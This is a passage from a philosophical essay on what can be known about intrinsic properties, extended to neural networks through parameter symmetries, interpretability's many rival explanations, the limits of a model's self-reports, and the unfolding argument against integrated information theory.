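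The two arguments have the same form, and both fail if a thing's intrinsic nature fixes what it can do, but they concern different properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* points out that Langton writes about intrinsic properties, Lewis about fundamental ones and Simon Blackburn about categorical ones, which do not consist in a power to do anything. Having three atoms as parts seems to be an intrinsic property of a water molecule, but it isn't a fundamental one. So Lewis can say we know that the molecule has this property, while Langton's Kant apparently cannot.

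### Is this only ordinary scepticism?

Schaffer accepts that the worlds in the table are possible and that we cannot tell them apart. He denies that this prevents us from knowing which properties exist. Lewis's argument depends on the assumption that if we cannot distinguish our world from another possible one, we do not know which of them is ours. The same assumption would imply that nobody knows she has hands, because she cannot distinguish her situation from that of a brain in a vat with the same experiences. Schaffer concludes that anyone who can answer the general sceptic can answer Lewis in the same way.

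Schaffer goes through the standard answers to skepticism. Some philosophers hold that we perceive the world directly, so they can say that a person who puts a finger in an electric socket perceives charge. Others say that "know" has a stricter meaning in philosophical discussions than elsewhere, so they can allow that we know about charge in the looser sense. Still others reject the possibility that we are brains in vats because the real world better explains our experiences. Schaffer suggests that they can also reject the possibility that properties have exchanged roles, as more complex or less conservative.

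This last answer does not work as well here. A world in which P and Q had swapped roles last Tuesday would be more complicated than ours, but a world in which Q has always made like things repel would not be, because it has the same number of properties and its laws have the same form. The choice is like the one between the hidden bits 0, 1 and 1, 0 in the earlier box, where neither arrangement was simpler.

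Schwarz, in *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, sees a further difference. He thinks that people have no beliefs about the intrinsic nature of charge for a sceptic to attack, whereas he does believe that some neurons in the visual cortex of primates respond to horizontal lines, and a sceptic may tell him that this belief is unjustified. Schaffer could reply that anyone who believes that a brick has mass has a belief about Q, because "mass" refers to Q. But someone in the world with exchanged roles would use the word in the same way to refer to P. Each could be right about her own world, but neither could say how the property she was referring to differed from the other's.

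Schaffer's reply therefore protects ordinary claims to know about mass and charge. But it does not refute the claim that no evidence could rule out a world in which fundamental properties have swapped roles, which Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, takes to be the core of Lewis's thesis.

Alastair Wilson also thinks that scepticism about quiddities is much harder to avoid than scepticism about the external world, but he says that quidditists can live with it. He thinks John Hawthorne raises a stronger objection to their view by asking why philosophers should believe in distinctions that science never needs.

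### Properties that are nothing but their roles

Sydney Shoemaker and others avoid Lewis's conclusion by denying that properties have quiddities. If charge is nothing more than its role, which includes making like charges repel, no other property could take over that role. The three rows of the table would then describe the same world, and there would be no fact about which row is ours. Ontic structural realism, a more radical view, extends this idea to objects. James Ladyman and Steven French proposed that structure is fundamental, rather than a set of relations among things with hidden natures.

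These views pass part of the test for deleting undetectable quantities, because the laws require something to play each role but do not depend on which property it is. However, they have trouble with laws that treat two properties alike. Schaffer borrows an example from Hawthorne. Suppose F and G each produce H on their own, and together they also produce I. F and G then have the same role in the laws. If a property is nothing but its role in the laws, F and G are a single property. But then nothing can have one without the other, and the law about having both makes no sense.

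One response is to distinguish properties by what they actually cause, even if their roles have the same form. Suppose the only two laws are that F produces G and that H produces I. F and H then differ because F causes G and H causes I. But an observer who sees one property produce another cannot tell whether she is seeing F produce G or H produce I. A view that allows for such a world therefore still allows the kind of hidden difference it was meant to remove.

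The role-only view also implies that like charges could not attract. Yet a student who gets Coulomb's law backwards seems to believe something false that could have been true. Defenders reply that she is imagining a different property, which Schaffer calls "schmarge". He compares them to someone who insists that talking donkeys are impossible and that anyone who imagines one is really imagining a donkey-like animal. Without an independent reason to think the student is imagining a different property, the same reply could be used to defend any claim that something is impossible.

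### Rival theories or a hidden fact

If quidditism is true, the fact about which property makes like things repel is inaccessible. The laws of physics give no probability that one property fills a role instead of another, so nobody could guess with any confidence which one does, whereas one can sometimes guess whether a GRW collapse has occurred.

We can turn each row of the table into a rival theory by adding to the Ramsey sentence the claim that a particular property (P, Q or R) makes like things repel. These theories are empirically equivalent, and they are rivals only because there is a hidden fact about which property has that role. If properties are nothing but their roles, the theories are not rivals.

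The dispute between quidditism and the role-only view is a case of underdetermination, like the choice between theory A, on which the box had two hidden bits, and theory B, on which it had one bit that the lamp revealed. No observation could show whether quiddities exist but are unknown to us, or don't exist at all. Philosophers have to decide on other grounds, such as economy, which favours the role-only view, and the apparent possibility of symmetrical laws, which favours quidditism.

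### Does experience reveal an intrinsic nature?

How much we are missing depends on what quiddities are like. P and Q might be distinct without differing in any other way, in which case there may be little more to learn about P than that it plays a certain role in our world. Or each might have its own character, as the look of red and the look of blue do. Russellian monists believe we are already acquainted with at least one such character, because we are conscious.

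Russellian monism takes its name from Russell, who held that we know the intrinsic character of our own perceptions directly but only the structure of the rest of the world. Russellian monists add that the intrinsic natures physics leaves out are either conscious qualities or ingredients from which consciousness arises. On this view, a person who tastes coffee would know directly the intrinsic character of something that physicists can describe only by its structure.

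Lewis recognised a possible exception of this kind. According to Majeed (2016), it assumes both that all the fundamental properties found in our world are qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and that having an experience is enough to know which property its quale is. If both are true, a word such as "pain" could name a fundamental property directly rather than as whatever plays a certain role. The word would then stay in the Ramsey sentence as an ordinary word, and the sentence would be false in a world where another property played the role of pain.

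The assumption about experience is doubtful. People had headaches for thousands of years without learning that nerve cells were involved. If a headache is a brain process, feeling one seems to leave out most of what it is. A Russellian monist can answer that neuroscience describes what the process does while the feeling reveals its intrinsic nature, so we should not expect to learn one from the other. This is consistent, but it gives no reason to think that the feeling reveals any intrinsic nature rather than being one more effect of the process.

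The other assumption implies that electrons have something like feelings. Russellian monists who find this hard to believe can say that the fundamental properties are not conscious themselves but produce consciousness in the right combinations. But then a person who tastes coffee is acquainted only with the result of the combination, not with the fundamental properties. Even if electrons do have qualia, the taste of coffee involves billions of brain cells, and if the taste is a blend of countless tiny qualities that the drinker cannot pick out, she has not identified any of them.

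Even if she could identify one, she would still have to find out which role it plays, since Lewis asked which property fills which role. She also could not tell anyone else what she had discovered. Henri Poincaré observed that people cannot communicate their sensations of two shades of green, only relations between them, such as that one is darker. If two qualities swapped roles throughout the world, her experiences might be quite different, but her brain would work the same way and she would describe the coffee in the same words.

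She would also be just as confident that she had identified the quality, because her judgements depend on the same brain processes. Critics can argue that a judgement she would have made anyway cannot count as knowledge of which quality she is experiencing. Russellian monists reply that acquaintance consists in having the experience itself, not in making a judgement caused by the quality.

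## What can be worked out about a neural network's internal structure

We can study an electron only from the outside. An artificial neural network also has an internal structure that its behaviour reveals only in part, but anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it. We can therefore compare what an observer learns from the network's behaviour with what she learns when she can also read the numbers.

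A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through hidden units, which are usually arranged in layers. Each hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. In a language model, the inputs represent a piece of text and the outputs give probabilities for what comes next.

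Here is a network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive or, or XOR.

### Moore's machines

In 1956 Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and watching what it does. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates one of his theorems. There is a machine in which some experiment can tell any two states apart, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. A machine with a lamp, two buttons and four states is enough to show this:

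| State | Lamp | After button 0 | After button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the machine starts in state A. The lamp is off, so the experimenter knows only that the state is A, B or C. If she presses button 0, the lamp comes on, which rules out B as the starting state. But A and C both lead to D, so no later press can show which of them the machine started in. If she presses button 1 instead, the lamp stays off, which rules out C as the starting state, but A and B both lead to C, so she can't tell those two apart. Whichever button she presses first, she loses the information she would need to identify the starting state.

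*Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The experimenter is also like Bob, who could not find the spin direction of a single electron but could estimate it from thousands of copies. If she had two machines in the same state, she could press a different button on each and identify the state every time. Unlike Bob, she could also open the machine to see its state.

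She can't discover other facts from outside, however many copies she has. For example, a new machine could have an extra state E that is exactly like C, with the lamp off and both buttons leading to D, and button 1 could take the machine from A to E instead of to C. It would have five states instead of four, but no sequence of button presses would make its lamp behave differently from the original's. This matters for neural networks because some of them work much like Moore's machines. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, some networks read a sentence one word at a time, and researchers in the 1990s described these as machines with a finite number of states.

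### Different weights, same behaviour

Suppose a hidden ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and no bias. For an input x, it contributes 3 × max(0, 2x) to the next layer, which is 6x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit with weights 6 and 1 contributes 1 × max(0, 6x), which is the same. In general, for an incoming weight w, a bias b, an outgoing weight v and any positive number α,

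(v/α) × max(0, αwx + αb) = v × max(0, wx + b)

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that the bias has to grow along with the incoming weight. The activation also differs between the two units (2 in one and 6 in the other when x is 1), so behaviour does not reveal how large an activation is.

The order of the units within a layer doesn't affect the output either, because the next layer only adds up their contributions. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and for a thousand units the number of orders has 2,568 digits. Since every ReLU unit also has a scaling factor that can take any positive value, each network belongs to an infinite family of networks with the same outputs.

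Language models contain attention heads as well, which determine how strongly each piece of a text affects the processing of the others. A head calculates these strengths from the product of two matrices of weights, W_Q and the transpose of W_K. If we multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix A and compensate in W_K, the product stays the same:

(W_Q A)(A⁻¹W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

This is the matrix version of replacing 2 × 3 with 6 × 1. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists it with other symmetries, including reordering the heads.

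Networks in the same family are empirically equivalent, and facts such as the order of the units are inaccessible to anyone who can only supply inputs and read outputs. A language model's reports about itself are also outputs, so relying on them does not make these facts accessible.

Most researchers regard these differences as harmless. Changing the order of the units is like exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. The network's computation stays the same, although the numbers in the file are stored in a different order.

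Scaling is less trivial, because it matters if training continues. Suppose x is 1, so that both units contribute 6, and the correct answer is 5. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, and the learning rate is 0.01, one training step reduces the first unit's contribution to about 5.87 and the second's to about 5.63. A person who can retrain the network as well as query it can therefore find out which unit it contains without reading the weights, but a person who can only query it cannot. So whether the fact is inaccessible depends on which investigations the observer can carry out.

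### Recovering a network from its behaviour

Apart from such differences, behaviour can reveal much about a network's structure. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel considered networks whose units use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. They announced that, "aside from technicalities", knowing the outputs for all inputs determines the number of layers and units and every weight and bias. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, gave the detailed mathematics. Tanh networks have a sign-reversal symmetry, because −3 tanh(−2x) = 3 tanh(2x), but no scaling symmetry.

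ReLU networks allow a more direct method. Consider a unit that contributes 3 × max(0, 2x − 4). Its contribution is 0 until x reaches 2 and then rises by 6 for every increase of 1 in x, so a plot of the output shows a bend at 2 and a slope of 6 after it. The position of the bend depends on the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, and the slope is the product of the two weights. The graph therefore determines this ratio and this product, which scaling leaves unchanged, but not the individual weights and bias.

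Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to networks with many layers. When a network has several inputs, the bends form boundaries between regions in which the output is a linear function of the inputs. They proved that these boundaries reveal the architecture, weights and biases, and that in many cases only the order and scaling of the units remain undetermined. They could often find the boundaries by querying the network. Their method fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs.

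It also cannot fully recover every network. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes max(0, −h − 1), where h is the activation of a ReLU unit in the first. Since h is never negative, the result is always 0, so the unit's outgoing weight could be anything. Rolnick and Kording's result depends on a condition about the regions, and in 2021 *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* reported no simple way to tell from a network's weights whether it meets that condition.

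Later work has tried to establish how common such exceptions are. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that, under conditions that are again geometric, two networks of the same shape that compute the same function differ only in order and scaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that networks with no symmetries beyond these make up a set of positive size among all possible settings of the weights, and describes four ways in which other symmetries arise. Many failures come from redundant units like the one that is always 0, and *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) connects these failures to networks that could be smaller and still compute the same function.

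Even so, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports no known general description of which ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer are equivalent. Less is known about attention. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that the outputs of a set of attention heads determine a standard form for those heads, in which heads that calculate the same attention strengths are merged. But for deep networks with ordinary, non-linear attention, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes the question as open. Nobody yet knows how much could be worked out about a large language model's weights, even from its output for every possible text.

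Behaviour may determine part of a network's structure even where it doesn't determine the weights. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models behave identically and meet certain standard conditions, an invertible affine map converts the activations in one model's final layer into those in the other's. Such a map can stretch, rotate and shift the activations but cannot rearrange them arbitrarily. For example, points that lie on a straight line in one model also lie on a straight line in the other. An outside observer could then know how the activations are related to one another without knowing their values, which is the kind of knowledge structural realists believe we have of the unobservable world. Newman's objection does not apply here, because an affine map, unlike an arbitrary pairing of activations, limits how the two sets can be related.

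### Explaining a network whose numbers are all known

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it and read any activation, so no activation is inaccessible to them. But billions of numbers do not explain much. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simpler algorithm that the network carries out and for the units that carry it out. Even when the evidence includes every weight and activation, it may not determine which algorithm that is.

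In the small XOR network, h₁ is above 0 when a or b is 1, and h₂ is above 0 when both are 1. We could say that the network computes OR and AND, then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. We could also say that it outputs 1 if OR and AND differ. The two accounts agree on all four inputs because AND is never true when OR is false.

Anyone with access to the network can decide between the two accounts by creating a combination of activations that no input produces. They take h₁ from a run on the inputs 0, 0 and h₂ from a run on 1, 1, so that OR is false and AND is true. The output is then 0 − 2 = −2. If outputs above ½ count as 1 and all others as 0, the answer is 0, as the first account predicts, whereas the second predicts 1. Researchers call this exchange of activations between runs an interchange intervention.

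Other ambiguities remain. Suppose a larger network has two copies of the first hidden unit, and its output is h₁ + h₁′ − 4h₂. It still computes XOR, even if we delete either copy. Researchers call a part of a network that produces the behaviour on its own a circuit, and this network contains three: two with one copy each, and one with both.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the tests that interpretability researchers use. They trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units, which made it small enough for a computer to check every circuit, and they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

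They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every unit in it. A unit's activation can often fit more than one gate. In the first XOR network, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if we count everything above 0 as true, and AND if we count only 2 as true. The second reading fails in that network because h₂ already computes AND, and two copies of AND aren't enough to determine the output. The network that Méloux and colleagues trained had far more consistent readings, about 536 per circuit on average and 45,543 in all, not counting those that merely exchange 0 and 1.

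The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of units that matched its steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are undercounts because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

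Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could conclude only that the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

The counts mix different kinds of disagreement. Some rival explanations name different algorithms, while others locate the same algorithm in different units, as with the duplicate copies of h₁. The circuit test also deletes everything outside the circuit without measuring what the deleted part contributed. Many of the 85 circuits may therefore be partial descriptions of one mechanism.

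### When any algorithm fits any network

Matching an algorithm to a network's individual units is too restrictive if the network spreads each piece of information over many units. Researchers therefore describe the activations in new coordinates before they intervene. For example, they might replace the activations h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference, then swap only the sum between runs. If the network and the algorithm respond in the same way to such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

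The choice of coordinates matters a great deal. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that gives the right answers is a causal abstraction of every network that also gives them. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then preserve all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. The proof also assumes that in each layer some pattern of activations leads to each possible output, so that after an exchange the map can select a pattern that gives the answer the algorithm requires. Finally, it assumes that the inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can, and that the network has enough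 units, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's steps.

The small XOR network does not satisfy these assumptions. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations, so the network has discarded the value of a, and no map, however complicated, can recover it. Therefore, no algorithm that keeps a copy of a in the hidden layer is a causal abstraction of this network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of language models, using versions with 31 to 410 million weights and biases. In the task, a model might read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply the name Juana. The proposed algorithm determines whether the giver is the person named first, then picks the other name. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random. The two smallest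 models never learned the task, even when fully trained. A random network that cannot do the task does not contain an algorithm for it in any useful sense, so the perfect match must have come from the map.

Non-linear maps also erased differences between layers. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of items either both matched or both didn't, linear maps gave much worse results in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps gave almost perfect results in every layer. From the linear results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the third layer no longer contained the intermediate answers.

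This has the same form as Newman's objection to structural realism. Some relation will always fit if any list of pairs counts as a relation, and some map will always fit if any reversible function is allowed. The remedy is also the same, to allow only natural relations or, here, only simple maps. Most interpretability researchers allow only linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the score for a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests that the map captured something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally.

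Researchers can, however, test a map on examples it wasn't trained on, which Newman's critics could not do. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it did badly on sentences with another set. It had apparently memorised the examples. A map that must also work for unfamiliar names is less able to rely on memorisation.

### Narrowing the field

The restriction to linear maps has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stored a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, although small networks trained for the purpose do so. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps produce false matches by connecting unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers were looking for. With more flexible maps, the researchers could make it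 appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter maps avoid such mistakes but miss whatever the network stores in a more complicated way.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further requirements: assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. By its own assessment, these reduce the problem of contrived maps but do not eliminate it. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring circuits with fewer parts still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

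Their networks were tiny, but the evidence so far suggests that the ambiguity persists in larger ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights and biases. It treats them as versions of one mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in language models from three families and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

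Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give the same predictions. They also mention a pragmatic view, which they associate with van Fraassen among others, that an explanation only has to serve its purpose and that several can do so equally well.

The pragmatic attitude is easier to accept for neural networks than in physics because researchers have full access to the network. The weights determine the result of every possible intervention, so when two explanations predict different results, a researcher can carry out the intervention and reject at least one of them. Two explanations that predict the same result for every intervention agree about everything the network would do, including internally, and Norton would suspect that they are one explanation in different words. A realist about algorithms could insist that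 only one of them describes what the network is really computing, but she would need to say what makes that true, since neither the weights nor their effects do.

This applies only to explanations that cover the whole network, and researchers usually have to work with partial ones. In the XOR network with two copies of h₁, a researcher who had found only the circuit containing the first copy would have an explanation that reproduces every output. The network would still compute XOR if she deleted that copy, because the other copy is enough, but she might expect it to fail.

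## What a model's reports could never reveal about it

People can ask a language model what is going on inside it. Its answer is a self-report, a statement that a system makes about its own internal states or structure. Only experiments can establish how accurate self-reports are, but a short argument shows that they could never reveal some facts, however good the models became.

### The argument from identical outputs

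1. A self-report is an output.
2. Two systems that compute the same function give the same output for every input.
3. Therefore, two such systems give the same self-report in answer to every question.
4. Therefore, if the systems differ in some property, their self-reports alone cannot show which system has it.

Language models usually pick their words at random, according to the probabilities they compute. Two models that compute the same function give every possible report the same probability, so asking a thousand times doesn't help tell them apart.

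Suppose a researcher asks a model whether unit 17 in a certain layer is more active than unit 18, and the model answers yes with probability 70%. She then swaps the two units along with their weights, which doesn't change the function the model computes. The probability of a yes is therefore still 70%, but the correct answer has reversed. If yes was correct before the swap, the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. The two accuracies add up to 100% whatever the probability of a yes, so the model's average accuracy over the two arrangements is always 50%, the same as guessing.

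This matters little if the order of the units only reflects how the file stores them. The researcher could instead ask whether any unit in the layer responds mainly to French text. The answer is the same in both arrangements, so the argument does not rule out the model answering correctly.

If two chips carry out exactly the same arithmetic, a model's reports cannot show which chip it is running on. But real chips round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. On a chip that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Chips that add in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and a report could in principle depend on the difference.

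A model's report can reveal a property only if the property affects the report. A property may change a model's other outputs without changing its reports. For example, damage to a network could make a model worse at arithmetic without changing its answer when someone asks whether it is good at arithmetic.

### What a model can know anyway

A model's developers can tell it what hardware it runs on, either in its instructions or through its training data. This is consistent with the argument, because different instructions are different inputs, and different training usually produces a different function. So a model may know facts about itself that it could not have discovered by introspection, just as a person may know their blood type from a laboratory test. But its reports of those facts are then only as accurate as its source. If the developers move the model to new hardware and forget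 to update the instructions, it will keep naming the old hardware.

A report can also be reliable in every situation that actually arises. Suppose a company runs one model only on chip A and another only on chip B, and trains each to name its own chip. The reports vary with the hardware, much as the train's speedometer varied with absolute motion because the railway never moved, but they would become false if someone swapped the chips. This objection shows that the reports are reliable while the company keeps to its arrangement, but a user cannot learn from the reports whether it has.

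Finally, a system might register a state that it never reports. We could add to the small XOR network a unit that is active whenever h₂ is, with an outgoing weight of 0. This unit would register something about the network's internal state without changing the output. The argument is about reports, so it does not rule out unreported self-knowledge, if that is what such a unit has. A researcher could find the unit by reading the weights. But the unit would not register the order of the other units, because reordering them moves its connections too.

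### Breuer's theorem

The argument from identical outputs concerns what a system's reports can show to anyone. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, considered what observers can find out for themselves and proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not their laws involve chance.

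*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in terms of an inference map, which takes each state of the whole system to the state of the observer within it, called the restricted state. If two states of the whole system have the same restricted state, the observer cannot tell them apart. Such a pair exists unless the observer's state determines everything else in the system. The theorem assumes that the observer is only part of the system, and that what an observer can tell now depends only on the observer's state now.

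For example, suppose the system consists of one bit outside the observer and one bit inside. Writing the outside bit first, its states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. An observer whose bit is 1 cannot tell 01 from 11. She may still know the outside bit if a mechanism always copies it into hers, because then only 00 and 11 occur, and she can tell those apart. But the theorem covers all four states, including 01 and 10, in which the copy is wrong, and she could not tell from her own bit whether the mechanism had worked. Self-measurement can therefore be reliable under the theorem, but it cannot rule out every possible error from within.

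In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), Breuer applied his theorem to quantum theory. He concluded that an apparatus cannot determine whether the joint system of itself and the object it measures still has the interference that distinguishes a superposition from a mixture of definite states. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts the theorem but disputes this conclusion, arguing that an observer can examine individual results as well as their statistics.

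Outsiders are not subject to the same restriction. If we treat the output of the XOR network as the observer, it cannot distinguish the inputs 0, 0 from the inputs 1, 1, because the output is 0 both times. A researcher can distinguish them by reading h₁, which is 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. She could also add a second output that displays h₁. The theorem implies that whichever part of a model produces the reports will be unable to distinguish some states of the model and its surroundings, but it does not identify any fact that reports must always miss. It also does not prevent a model with access to its own weight file from looking up any weight.

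Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that observers cannot perfectly observe even their own states. By his definition, an observer perfectly observes a property only if it would answer correctly whatever state the observed system was in. When it observes itself, it must therefore answer correctly whatever state it is in. He also assumes that an observer able to test for a property can test for its absence by swapping "yes" and "no". He then asks whether an observer can determine that it observes some property of itself perfectly. In the state with the answers swapped, it has to say "no". But if this "no" is correct, it is itself a perfect observation, so the answer should have been "yes", a contradiction like that of the sentence "This sentence is false".

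Aerts adds that observers can still be right with high probability, and that his proof does not rule out a second observer finding that the first observes perfectly. The second observer could not establish its own perfection either. Engineers can therefore check an artificial system's self-reports in ways the system cannot, although they have no guarantee that they are infallible themselves.

A system may not be able to overcome these limits by adding a part that monitors the rest. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove a theorem that severely restricts self-observation, and they argue that giving such a higher-level part more powers does not remove the restriction. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) describes a simple classical world in which adding a part does not remove the uncertainty.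 Agents there have direct access to only some of their own variables, such as position. When an agent measures an object's position, the unknown momentum of the measuring part disturbs the result. Measuring that momentum requires another part, whose own momentum is also unknown, so the uncertainty moves to the new part. Ordinary software avoids this problem because a program can read a number in memory without changing it.

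### The unfolding argument

Consciousness researchers rely on reports much more than engineers who study neural networks do. In one kind of experiment, the researchers flash an arrow on a screen, then a shape that can prevent people from seeing the arrow. The arrow affects how quickly people respond even when they say they saw nothing, so the researchers need reports to find out whether anyone saw it consciously.

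According to integrated information theory, whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts affect one another. The theory's supporters calculate a number, φ, from this causal structure, and hold that a system is conscious if φ is greater than 0. φ is always 0 in a feedforward network, where signals travel only from input to output, and always above 0 in a recurrent network, where signals can return to units they have already passed through.

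Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Unfolding Argument* that recurrent and feedforward networks can behave in the same way. Suppose a recurrent unit keeps a running total by adding each new input to its previous activation. A chain of three units can compute the same total for three inputs without feedback if each unit adds one input to the total it receives from the unit before. In general, a feedforward network can match a recurrent one as closely as we like, although it often needs many more units.

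Doerig and colleagues' argument has four premises. Scientists rely on physical measurements based on people's reports about consciousness. For every recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same function unless it measures their internal workings. And scientists cannot assume in advance that certain internal workings indicate consciousness, because they are trying to find out which ones do. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is false if its supporters accept that the feedforward system can be conscious, and outside science if they insist that it is not.

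They imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that the rain is music to her ears. They also show how to raise φ without changing what a network does, by inserting a recurrent device with a high φ and then a feedforward network that undoes its effect, as one might add 5 and then subtract 5. With the right device, they could design a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it is experiencing the smell of ham.

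As evidence, supporters of the theory can point to a practical stand-in for φ that is high when people are awake and low when they are in a coma. Doerig and colleagues accept that φ may be a good marker of consciousness in humans, but suggest that this is because an efficient brain that has to fit inside a skull needs feedback. In a human brain, causal structure and function change together, so measurements that link φ to consciousness may equally link function to consciousness. Unfolded systems are the cases that would separate the two explanations, but their reports are the same on either view.

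### What the theory's defenders say

The most direct reply rejects the restriction on evidence about internal workings. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about a published defence of the theory, reports that the theory's defenders think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when comparing her with a black box that behaves the same way. If that evidence is allowed, two systems with the same outputs need not be equally good candidates for consciousness.

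A doctor may reasonably judge from a brain scan that a patient who cannot speak is conscious, because similar scans have accompanied reports of consciousness in other people. But the scan is evidence only because of those earlier reports, and they do not show whether consciousness depended on the brain's causal structure or its function. So the doctor still could not say whether someone with a feedforward implant consciously hears the rain.

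In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) also argue that if consciousness can change while everything measurable stays the same, it has no effect on what people say, and nobody can trust reports about experience. This is a problem for integrated information theory, because its supporters base its axioms on such reports. Defenders could answer that they know the axioms from their own experience, not from reports. They would then have to explain why their statements of the axioms deserve more trust than the same words from an unfolded copy of themselves.

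Other critics question how Doerig and colleagues describe the systems. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that integrated information theory may be compatible with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, if we describe function in finer detail. If the description includes what each part does, the recurrent and feedforward networks no longer have the same function. This may be a better way to classify the theory, but we cannot learn from reports how detailed the description should be. *Time consciousness* objects that unfolding adds layers in space and treats time as a series of separate moments at which a system receives an input or gives an output. But even if experience depends on a continuous process, a network that gives the same outputs at the same times will make the same reports.

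Integrated information theory may still be true even if its defenders concede that no report can test it in these cases. GRW theory also has hidden facts, but experiments could test its other predictions. The unfolding argument is most damaging if integrated information theory makes no comparable predictions.

### A dilemma for most theories of consciousness

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). To test a theory of consciousness, scientists compare the experience it predicts from data about a system's internal workings with the experience they infer from the system's reports or behaviour. Suppose that for every possible set of reports, they could substitute another system that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts a different experience. Kleiner and Hoel prove that in this case, either every inference from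 reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

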